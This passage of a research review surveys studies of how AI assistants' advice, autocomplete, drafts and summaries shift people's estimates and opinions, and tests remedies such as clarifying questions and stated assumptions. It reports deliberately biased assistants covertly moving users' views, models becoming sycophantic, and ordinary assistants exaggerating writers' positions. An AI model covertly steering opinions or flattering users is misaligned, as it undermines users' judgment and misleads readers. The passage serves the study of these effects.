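An assistant can also reduce the influence of an arbitrary number on people's estimates. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organization that studies how people make decisions, tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). BIT showed each participant either 100 or 50,000, told them the number was random, and asked whether more or fewer babies than that are born in the US each day. Participants then gave their own estimate. The correct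 answer is about 9,900.

Without an assistant, the higher anchor raised the median estimate by about 24,000. Among people who had to send the assistant at least one message before answering, it raised the median by about 2,000. Dividing these increases by the gap between the anchors gives an index of 0.48 without the assistant and 0.04 with it.

The assistant probably helped because a language model can give people a rough figure for how many babies are born each day, which is much better to rely on than a random number. If so, it gave people a better anchor without making them less prone to anchoring, and the benefit depended on the model's answer being correct and the question having one clear meaning.

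Dropout complicates the comparison because 94% of participants without an assistant finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use one. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI, and either trait could affect their estimates.

In BIT's other scenarios, requiring participants to use the assistant reduced the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to stay with a worse option because of money already spent, from 29 points to 16. But it increased the decoy effect, in which an unattractive option makes a similar one look better. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print. In user testing, the assistant could treat the expensive option as a pricing trick when only those two were offered, but call it the most logical choice when a print-only option was added at the same high price. It did not establish what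 the person wanted to read in either case.

When BIT removed the assistant and presented new decoy and sunk-cost scenarios a few minutes later, the groups no longer differed significantly. This is weak evidence against lasting influence, because the new scenarios tested whether the assistant had changed how people reason. A number such as "3%" can stay in a budget after the conversation ends even if the user's reasoning hasn't changed.

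### Whether to answer before seeing the advice

Having people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's may reduce anchoring. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this with 70 American physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group wrote their own assessments first, then pasted them into the system, which compared them with its own.

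Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Before consulting the AI, the second group's answers scored 75%. On final diagnoses and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second, a significant difference.

This result does not show that early advice is harmless. The AI alone was about as accurate as the physicians were with its help, and the researchers planted no errors, so following its answers more closely would usually have helped the physicians. Seeing advice first should do harm when the advice is wrong, and this trial was not designed to test that. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, likewise concluded from a different task that no single timing of advice suits every use.

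When users answer first, their answers may also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's assessment, but judging from the transcripts, the physician's answers seem to have influenced its analysis. A manager who writes, "I think sales rose about 3%. Did they?" may protect their own judgment from the assistant's but not get an independent answer. The manager could avoid this by writing the estimate down without showing it to the assistant.

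### When deferring is reasonable

Following advice that turns out to be wrong can be rational, as Collins argues about a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues. The researchers told participants that an AI system was 85% accurate and arranged the practice questions to match, then reduced its accuracy to 58% in the main part of one experiment. Participants who kept following it were relying on the best information they had. Collins objects to calling this "anchoring bias" because participants could have avoided the errors only by ignoring a source with a good record.

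Shaw and Nave's data support part of this argument. In their first experiment, the assistant was wrong on about half of the questions, yet people averaged about 51% accuracy with access to it and 46% without. At the same rates of use, access would have helped on average as long as the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time, and with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would have scored about 67%. They could have scored 90% by copying every answer. With a good assistant, too little deference can therefore be the larger problem, as Collins suggests it often is.

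Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better source can be the best choice. The problem is that their participants followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice. A general warning to trust AI less would do little about this. Collins notes that in one of Rastogi's experiments, the conditions that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow correct advice, so overall performance hardly changed. Incentives with feedback worked better in Shaw and Nave's experiment because they helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

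The argument for deference is weaker for unstated interpretations, because a user may judge them by the assistant's record on facts. Suppose an assistant's facts are correct 98% of the time, but it interprets a manager's requests correctly 70% of the time. The manager can look up facts and will learn to trust them. They have far fewer chances to discover a wrong interpretation, so they may extend that trust to the interpretations. Deferring would then be reasonable given what the manager knows, but it would still mislead them in 30% of cases.

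### False answers and unstated readings

Nearly all of these experiments rely on false answers. Researchers planted these answers in most of the experiments, but the pathology system produced its own. An answer that rests on a silent assumption, however, may be true.

This difference could make a silent assumption harder to catch. Adding up the prices exposes the error in the bat-and-ball answer, but checking "Sales grew 3%" against the warehouse records would confirm the figure and make the manager more confident. Someone who rejects four in ten false answers might reject a much smaller share of true answers to the wrong question.

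However, users who had a definite meaning in mind need no expertise to spot a wrong reading if the answer reveals it. The rate at which people catch false answers could therefore overestimate or underestimate *q*, depending on how the assistant words its answer.

Some studies come closer to the problem without isolating it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gives people pension recommendations from two GPT models, one of which recommends riskier portfolios than the other. Neither recommendation is deliberately false, so the design can test whether savings depend on which model a person consults. In *Directional AI Advice*, researchers at a Chinese hospital gave randomly selected patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot routinely cautioned against using medications, a consistent lean similar to a default interpretation. In both studies, though, people can see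 what they are being advised to do, whereas users affected by a silent assumption can't see that there was a choice of interpretation.

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed people using AI agents for everyday tasks. The agents sometimes made incorrect assumptions about what users wanted, and many people using the agent Operator did not notice its errors. The study does not report how often people missed the incorrect assumptions in particular. *Is That Clear?* (2026) tested how clarifying questions affect checking. It planted answers that violated requirements already stated in the participant's instructions, so those answers were also plainly wrong.

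None of these experiments directly tests whether people notice when an assistant gives a true answer to a reading they did not intend. A direct test could ask participants to find out whether revenue rose by asking an assistant about "sales". Some would receive a false revenue figure, some the correct number of units sold labeled only "sales", and some the same number labeled "unit sales". Comparing how often each group objected would show whether people miss unstated readings more often than they miss errors, and how much adding the word "unit" helps.

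## Experiments on writing and summaries: do users' opinions move?

Unlike a pathologist's estimate of the share of tumor cells, an opinion has no correct value that researchers can check it against. Someone who asks an assistant to finish a sentence, draft a paragraph or summarize a review usually doesn't specify which position to take, how firmly to take it or which details matter. The assistant has to make these choices before it can write anything.

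Some experiments on writing use assistants that researchers have deliberately biased, and others use ordinary ones. Experiments with biased assistants can show how far opinions move when people don't notice the influence, but only experiments with ordinary assistants give direct evidence about assumptions that nobody planned.

### Biased autocomplete

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes the experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues that began this research. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose AI assistant favored or opposed social media took the assistant's side twice as often as people who wrote alone. They were also significantly more likely to say they held the assistant's opinion.

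Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) gives the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor testing, and could accept each one by pressing tab. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions.

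Afterward, people who had written with the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5 than people who had written alone, about half the distance from "not sure" to the next point. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the AI's views into their own text.

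About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of the suggested words, yet this group's opinions also moved. They may have put the suggested ideas into their own words, or only read them. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because people chose whether to accept suggestions and the first experiment had no record of their earlier opinions.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some of them saw suggestions from GPT-4 as they wrote, and these leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier opinions toward the AI's position, while people who wrote alone did not.

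Few participants noticed the bias. Roughly three-quarters of those who had AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Some of the others may have been unsure rather than aware of the bias. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

One suggestion shows why the bias was easy to miss. When a participant typed "In my view," the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Many people sincerely hold that view, and the sentence reads like a normal continuation, but the participant had not yet said what they thought. An ordinary assistant might complete the sentence differently for different people, so its influence would probably be less consistent than in this experiment.

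### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between seeing a suggestion and changing one's mind. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant. Each person watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking as suggestions appeared. The researchers also analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment, including 462 in which people wrote without AI.

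In the interviews, a suggestion usually appeared after the writer had paused for a second or two, while they were still working out what to say. The writer read it and decided whether they agreed. If they accepted it, they often then changed the wording or added a personal example. One participant deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit made the claim more cautious but kept the assistant's point.

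People can accept a suggestion simply because they see nothing false in it, even when it replaces what they would otherwise have said. Another participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they could not control which ideas the assistant offered. One participant disliked the assistant's positive suggestions so much that they wrote counterarguments, so the assistant still determined the subject. Two others read the first few suggestions in full, then began pressing tab before reaching the end of the sentence. If this is common, users' chance of noticing a wrong interpretation could fall within minutes.

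According to the logs, people with an assistant took an average of 31% of their essay text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. The odds that an essay mentioned a topic were about four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. A topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays would then appear in about 50%. In the words people typed themselves, the odds of a mention were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

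These figures probably overstate the assistant's effect. The assistant based its suggestions on the text so far, so someone who had already begun writing about bullying would see more suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal. A better comparison is between people given a positive assistant and people given a critical one, since participants did not choose which they got. The first group wrote more about global connections, and the second wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

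### Ordinary assistants and drafted opinions

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that were not instructed to favor a side. Their first three studies involved 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers, all in the UK. In the main study, 1,501 writers each considered three political proposals from a pool balanced between left and right. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

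Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

Separate readers then rated both versions without knowing that AI might be involved. They judged the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs to be more extreme in their opinions, more confident and more optimistic. They also saw these writers as more privileged, with 5.3 times the odds of being placed in a higher education category and 4.4 times the odds of being placed in a higher income category. The writers had separately rated how acceptable they would find changes like these.

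| How the writer or text seemed | Change with AI (points out of 100) | Writers' average tolerance (higher is more acceptable) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers objected to seeming more extreme, and generally to changes in how readers saw their emotions or background, but they still chose text that had these effects.

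The AI changed readers' impressions more when the writer gave it less information. Across 20 attributes, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it received the list of reasons. When it received the whole paragraph, the change was 6.0 points if the instruction was to "improve" it and 4.8 if the instruction was to "rewrite" it. A model that knows only that someone's agreement is 80 out of 100 has to choose the arguments, tone and degree of certainty, so it makes sense that its defaults would matter more. But about half of the change remained when the writer supplied a full paragraph, so asking writers for more detail in advance would remove only part of it. "Improve" is also a vague request, because a writer may want better grammar without sounding more certain.

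The three models had almost the same average effect, between 8.6 and 8.8 points, and no two shifted any attribute significantly in opposite directions. But in Gao and Xiao's study of trading volume, the answer depended heavily on the model. A writer who switches between these three assistants will probably find the same tendencies in each, so their effects are less likely to cancel out.

It is debatable whether the changes are "distortion". Röttger and colleagues measured them against readers' impressions of the writer's own paragraph, which may not accurately reflect what the writer thinks. Someone who agrees strongly with a proposal but writes hesitantly might get a more accurate paragraph from the AI, so the writers who said that the AI version reflected their opinion better may have been right. This argument is weaker for people who had already written as firmly as they meant to.

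The study also did not measure whether the writers' own opinions changed. Writers who approve a firmer paragraph as their own might become firmer in their opinion, since the experiments with biased autocomplete suggest that what people write can change what they think. Researchers could test this by asking writers to rate their agreement again after they edit the AI's paragraph.

Readers' opinions did move. In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues had 7,996 new readers rate their agreement with proposals before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. Another 802 readers played a game in which they could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's writer, and they gave about 1.6 pence more to writers who had used AI.

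Both effects were larger for paragraphs where the AI had changed readers' impressions most. The AI's advantage in persuasion was 2.9 points for these paragraphs and not significant for those where it had changed impressions little. However, the AI tended to change impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so part of its advantage may come from comparison with a poor original.

### Why warnings failed

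In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people before they wrote, and others immediately afterward, that the assistant was biased. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions, although the researchers had expected warnings to help. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of them, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Röttger and colleagues got a similar result with ordinary assistants. They recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up message, such as a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the message before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing which version they preferred. The messages had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or which version they chose.

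The researchers infer that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept the changes. That may be too strong, because a writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate opinions without noticing that it has exaggerated this one. The message did not identify the words that made the paragraph more extreme or offer a milder version, so the writer still had to find the problem alone.

The same limitation applies to the warnings about biased autocomplete. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, told Dolan that people may need a warning at the moment they see a suggestion. These failures are good evidence that a general disclaimer does little, but weaker evidence that stating assumptions would fail too, because a stated assumption points to a specific choice in the answer.

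General knowledge of AI may not protect users much either. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper that also tested deliberately biased models, found only a weak correlation between knowing more about AI and being less influenced by the models.

Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before using AI, so he knows the idea started with him. The writers in Röttger's experiment had all done this, and most still preferred the AI's paragraph. Writing first gives people a record to compare with the AI's draft and may help protect their opinions, but it did not stop these writers from giving readers a different impression of themselves.

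### The trade-off in reducing the change

If warnings don't work, developers could try to change what the assistant writes. Röttger and colleagues tested two ways to reduce how extreme AI makes writers seem, using 769 new writers. The first was to instruct the model to preserve the writer's position. AI made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme with the instruction and 7.4 points more extreme without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

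The second method used reward models, models trained to score text. One predicted how readers would perceive the position in an AI-written paragraph. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how readers would perceive the paragraph the writer would have written alone. The assistant wrote several drafts, and the system chose the one whose predicted position was closest to the writer's. This method did not require retraining the assistant.

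This reduced the increase in perceived extremity by more than half, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. The chosen drafts had less of what writers liked, as the AI's boosts to perceived confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27% and its boost to perceived knowledge by about 17%.

These losses occurred because readers' impressions tend to be correlated. The stronger a writer's position seemed, the more confident the writer tended to seem, with a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. A system that selects drafts for a milder position will therefore tend to select less confident ones too. Conversely, if developers train an assistant on users' preferences and users choose drafts that sound clearer and more confident, the training may also make the assistant more extreme, even though users say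 they don't want that.

Röttger and colleagues suspect that this trade-off will be hard to remove entirely. Their experiment tested only one way of selecting among drafts, and selection can't yield a paragraph that is both clear and moderate if the assistant never writes one. Training a model to write such paragraphs might reduce user satisfaction less than selection does.

### Summaries that change the tone

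A request to summarize a review leaves open whether the summary should keep the balance of praise and criticism or just report the verdict. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often ordinary models changed a text's tone without being asked. A separate model labeled each original text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models tested. In 10.12% of cases, the summary gave too much weight to the early part of the text.

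*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports the direction of the changes for four models. Each model summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. In the interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. The results for the reviews were as follows.

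| Model | Any change | Positive to neutral | Negative to neutral | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 6.7% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 21.2% | 6.9% | 2.2% |

A summary can receive a different sentiment label from the original review without being wrong. One reviewer praised a Samsung tablet's apps and appearance, complained about its storage and battery, and ended by saying they were returning it. The labeling model classified the review as neutral and GPT-3.5's summary as negative. The negative summary might be more useful to a shopper who wants to know whether the tablet is any good, but someone who cares mainly about apps would miss most of the praise, and the summary doesn't indicate that it favors one purpose over the other.

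The researchers also tested whether a change in tone affects readers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read reviews of products such as headsets and radios, either in the original or as AI summaries. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The often-quoted figure of "32% more likely" is the difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 62%.

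This is evidence that a summary can change a choice, but it greatly overstates the effect of a typical summary. The researchers selected examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, which occurred in only about 1% to 2% of review summaries in the earlier results. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less likely to buy. A study of randomly chosen summaries might find a small average effect in either direction, with large effects on a few purchases. The models were also mostly small and are now old, so the rates may not apply to current assistants.

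### Detail and confidence in answers

An assistant also decides how much evidence to include and how sure to sound, since users rarely specify either. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 304 American adults. Participants rated factual claims and controversial opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI message and rated them again. The researchers varied the message's detail (little or much) and tone (hesitant, neutral or highly confident).

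They measured the change as follows:

Belief shift = *a* × (second rating − first rating)

Here *a* is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it, so a positive number means movement toward the AI's position. If someone goes from 60 to 75 after a supportive message, the shift is 15 points, even though they agreed with the claim all along. Counting only reversals would miss this shift. For silent assumptions, such small movements could matter more than reversals, because people who haven't changed sides have little reason to think their opinion has moved.

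The average shift was 10.6 points after hesitant messages, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after highly confident ones. Adding detail, such as facts, statistics and citations, increased the shift by about 3.7 points. People with weaker initial beliefs moved more, which supports the concern that an assistant has the most influence on undecided users.

The neutral tone, which moved people most, was also the model's default. The model used words such as "might" or "possibly" only when the researchers asked for them. An assistant that answers in its usual style may therefore be close to its most persuasive, even if nobody intended that.

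However, people moved away from the AI's position more often when its messages were hesitant (23% of trials) than when they were neutral (18%). The AI was always right on factual claims, so hesitant wording could make people less accurate. Stating an assumption need not have this effect, because an assistant can do it without hedging the answer, as in "Taking sales as revenue, they fell 2%." The experiment did not test wording of this kind.

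The opinion task is the closer parallel to the writing experiments because it had no correct answer. The researchers assigned the AI's positions so that it supported each person's initial view half of the time. After reading its messages, people agreed with it 65% of the time. Because the positions were assigned, this result shows how people respond to an argument, not which way ordinary assistants lean.

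### How long the changes lasted

Wu's participants gave their second rating while they could still see the AI's message. Williams-Ceci's participants completed a survey after writing their essays. In the experiment on summaries, people said whether they would buy a product they had just read about, but the researchers did not check what they bought later.

The several weeks covered by the second autocomplete experiment came before the writing, so the results show that people's opinions had changed but not whether the change lasted. Dolan notes that it is still unclear whether the shift persists for weeks or months, or whether repeated exposure makes it larger.

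## Experiments on remedies: questions, stated assumptions and visible alternatives

A clarifying question, a stated assumption or a set of visible alternatives draws attention to a particular choice, unlike a general warning about bias. Researchers have tested clarifying questions most thoroughly. Their experiments show that a model can learn to ask much better questions, but also that people examine an answer less carefully after the assistant has asked them questions.

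### Training a model to ask better questions

M R and colleagues needed a way to score questions without paying people to answer thousands of them. They started with DOCCI, a collection of photographs that people had described in great detail, and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in four steps:

1. A language model splits a full description into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?"
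2. The program removes between 1 and 15 details, favoring important ones, and a model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
3. The assistant puts questions to a simulated user, a model that can see the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a final description, and another model checks how many of the removed details it contains. That share is the assistant's reward.

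The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above their average. If the assistant could guess a detail from the request alone, most attempts would include it, so including it did little to lift an attempt above the average. Asking a question that brought out a detail the assistant could not have guessed helped more.

The researchers then tested the assistant on 78 new images, with a simulated user who answered every question.

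| | Missing details recovered without questions | Recovered with one question per missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| After training | 13.6% | 78.2% |

Training made no significant difference when the assistant could not ask questions, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. Before training, asking the same number of questions recovered only 13 points more than guessing. Researchers who tested only the untrained model might therefore have concluded that clarifying questions are hardly worth asking.

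The assistant was worse at deciding how much to ask. When it could decide when to stop, with a limit of two questions per missing detail, it usually stopped too early. Recovery fell by 7 to 13 points across two trained versions and two kinds of simulated user. This is probably because the assistant always had a set number of questions during training, so it never practiced stopping. The reward also didn't account for the burden of answering, so training gave the assistant no basis for judging whether another question was worth the user's time.

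M R and colleagues also tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant then wrote a description for an image generator. Each participant used the trained model in half of their rounds and the untrained one in the rest.

The trained model's questions produced closer matches. Compared with a picture made from the participant's first request, similarity to the photograph rose by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their conversations were still longer, averaging 267 words instead of 195, because the trained model asked longer questions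 and received longer replies.

These gains in similarity are small, and nobody rated whether the pictures looked better. Both models asked questions, so the test compares good questions with poor ones and can't show how asking compares with guessing silently. The participants' first requests had a median length of 74 words, far longer than a question like "How did our sales do last year?" Because participants decided when to stop, the test doesn't show whether the model's tendency to stop early would have hurt them.

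### What people check after answering questions

A question can improve an answer and also change how the user reads that answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Chengbo Zheng and three colleagues measured the second effect with 180 people who each considered three everyday decisions, including choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half received a recommendation immediately. The others first answered two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

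Each recommendation had three paragraphs on different parts of the decision, and the questions covered two of those parts. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, a recommendation could respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but suggest a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | After two questions |
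|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, flawed answers | 39% | 52% |
| Named the flaw when asking for changes | 38% | 30% (difference not significant) |

Among people who had answered questions, acceptance rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 points for flawed ones. They were more willing to accept any answer, but their ability to tell good answers from bad hardly changed.

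Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. For participants who had answered no questions, the program chose between preferences at random, so its recommendations suited them less well. These participants requested changes based on personal taste in 19% of answers, compared with 11% for those who had answered questions. This also affects the figures for flawed answers, because someone who missed the flaw might still have rejected the answer for not suiting them. By a better measure, people left the flawed paragraph alone 57% of the time without questions and 66% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that questions make people miss more errors overall is therefore only suggestive.

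The comparison within the group that answered questions is stronger. These participants accepted 60% of answers and named the flaw in 23% when it was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% and 37% when it was elsewhere. Both differences were significant. People who had received no questions accepted 39% of flawed answers, which is close to the 43%, so most of the extra acceptance involved flaws in the parts the questions had covered.

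Clark's theory that people seek only enough understanding for their current purpose may explain this. Someone who chose to install the lock themselves and then reads a paragraph about doing so has evidence that the assistant understood them. They may then treat everything about installation as settled, including the deadline, which the question never mentioned. Participants who had answered questions did feel better understood (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7), but their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

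The experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation. The paragraphs that the questions covered also matched what participants had just chosen, and people might check a well-matched answer less carefully even if the assistant had guessed their preference. Researchers could test this by giving some people well-matched answers without asking them anything. Participants may also have read faster because the questions had already introduced the options. They also had a written list of requirements to check against, which users usually lack when an assistant makes a silent assumption.

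For the manager, reduced checking is probably a smaller problem than the ambiguity. With the invented penalties from the sales example, asking "Revenue or units?" cut the expected loss from 2.49 to 1.00. Suppose the answer also has a 10% chance of containing some other error, and the question lowers the manager's chance of catching it from 38% to 30%. The penalty for missing an error is 8.5 higher than for catching it, so the added loss is 0.1 × 0.08 × 8.5, or about 0.07. This is much smaller than the 1.49 saved by asking, but it may outweigh the benefit of a question that was barely worth asking.

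Vague doubts rarely led participants to change a flawed paragraph. After the experiment, the researchers explained each flaw and asked whether people had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed the specific problem had left the paragraph unchanged 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected that something was wrong and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. A remedy that names a specific choice therefore seems more promising than one that only makes users uneasy.

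### Whether a stated assumption is the real one

A stated assumption helps only if it shaped the answer, and a model might state a plausible assumption that had little to do with its reply. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) investigated this for assumptions about what a user wants from a conversation.

The researchers had models score, from 0 to 1, how strongly a user seemed to want things such as emotional support, validation or information. When one user wrote that their boyfriend had deleted all photos of them, GPT-4o scored the message 0.85 for emotional support and 0.8 for validation. Three people labeled a sample of messages, and the largest models' scores agreed moderately well with their labels, at about 0.72 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

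To test whether the scores had anything to do with the models' behavior, the researchers examined the internal activity of two Llama models. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a score from this activity. Each probe identifies a direction in the activity that goes with a stronger assumption. The researchers then pushed the model along that direction as it wrote:

steered activity = original activity + α × direction

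A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. When the researchers strengthened assumptions such as "the user wants emotional support", the replies became more validating. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made them less validating. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies vaguer. The effects on factual questions were weak.

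This is good evidence that models' stated assumptions correspond to something that influences their replies, but it doesn't show that a particular statement explains a particular reply. Many of the probes were trained on a different model's scores, so they may detect features of the message that any model would respond to. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the statements faithfully report what happens inside a model.

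Having a model state its assumptions can also change what it says next. In some cases, models became more sycophantic after they scored the user's wishes. A statement such as "Taking sales as revenue" could be useful because it commits the model to one reading for the rest of the answer. A wrong guess about someone's feelings could do harm for the same reason.

Such guesses may often be wrong. Cheng and colleagues wrote messages that indirectly sought reassurance and had people judge what kind of response each called for. When the message was to another person, 94% chose reassurance or emotional support over information, compared with 58% when it was to an AI system. The two tasks were worded differently, with one about what the writer was seeking and the other about what the participant would expect from an AI. But a further test with more similar wording also found that people wanted more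 information and practical help from AI. The models still assumed a strong desire for validation, which suggests that their default assumptions about what users want come from conversations between people. Cheng and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether users would correct these assumptions if they were shown them.

### People working with visible assumptions

Few experiments have tested how people use assumptions they can see, and those experiments are small. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) describes one with 18 experienced Python programmers. The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. In one task, participants had to find the five best-rated products by the skincare brand Nivea, but the AI tended to overlook several Nivea sub-brands in the data.

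*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) compared an ordinary chat interface with two systems that let participants edit the AI's assumptions. Participants felt more in control with the editable systems. But across all three, they declared a task finished while errors remained in 31 of 108 attempts. The chat accounted for 13 of these and the editable systems for 10 and 8, out of 36 attempts each, and the differences were not significant.

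The chat interface also displayed assumptions, so the experiment tested the effect of being able to edit them, not the effect of seeing them. One participant reported going along with the fixed assumptions but looking at the editable ones more critically. Overall, participants missed errors in more than a quarter of attempts with assumptions on the screen, even though they knew their job was to find the AI's mistakes.

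A system that combined questions with a written record did better. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) had 14 programmers use their system, Aporia, to add features to a website for managing academic conferences. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" and keeps each decision in a list the programmer can edit. For comparison, each programmer also did a similar task with Claude Code.

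Afterward, without looking at their program, participants described how it behaved. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described were wrong, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that people unconnected with a paper could see nothing, but the program let them open the PDF. Participants reported about the same workload with both systems, although they made about three times as many decisions with Aporia.

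Better understanding may not explain all of this improvement. Aporia turned each decision into automatic tests, so its programs may have followed the participants' decisions more closely. A more direct measure of silent assumptions is the number of rules in the program that participants never mentioned. One participant, for instance, described who could review a paper but not that the program listed reviewers alphabetically. Participants left out an average of 1.7 rules with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, but the difference was not significant. One participant also admitted to clicking "yes" on some questions without thinking much about them.

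Assistants can also list their assumptions after finishing the work. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) has a model inspect a program and record every choice the request did not require. All 180 programs in the test contained at least two such choices, with an average of 3.8. In one example, the request was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The program returned the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, and an empty list if there was no such pair.

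Unlike asking in advance, this approach does not require anyone to predict which gaps will matter, because the finished program already contains the choices. But the lists were incomplete and sometimes included choices the program had not made. On a measure that penalizes both problems, the best open-source setup scored 0.66 out of 1. Most of the reference lists came from GPT-4o without human review, so this score partly measures agreement between models.

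Correcting an assumption was also harder than reading it. When Wu changed one choice and had the system rewrite only the affected code, about 17% of the programs no longer compiled, usually because other parts depended on the old choice. Rewriting the whole program avoided this problem but changed much more of the code. Wu tested the system on benchmark tasks rather than with programmers, so the results don't show whether a list of four assumptions helps people notice the important one.

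### Showing the alternatives

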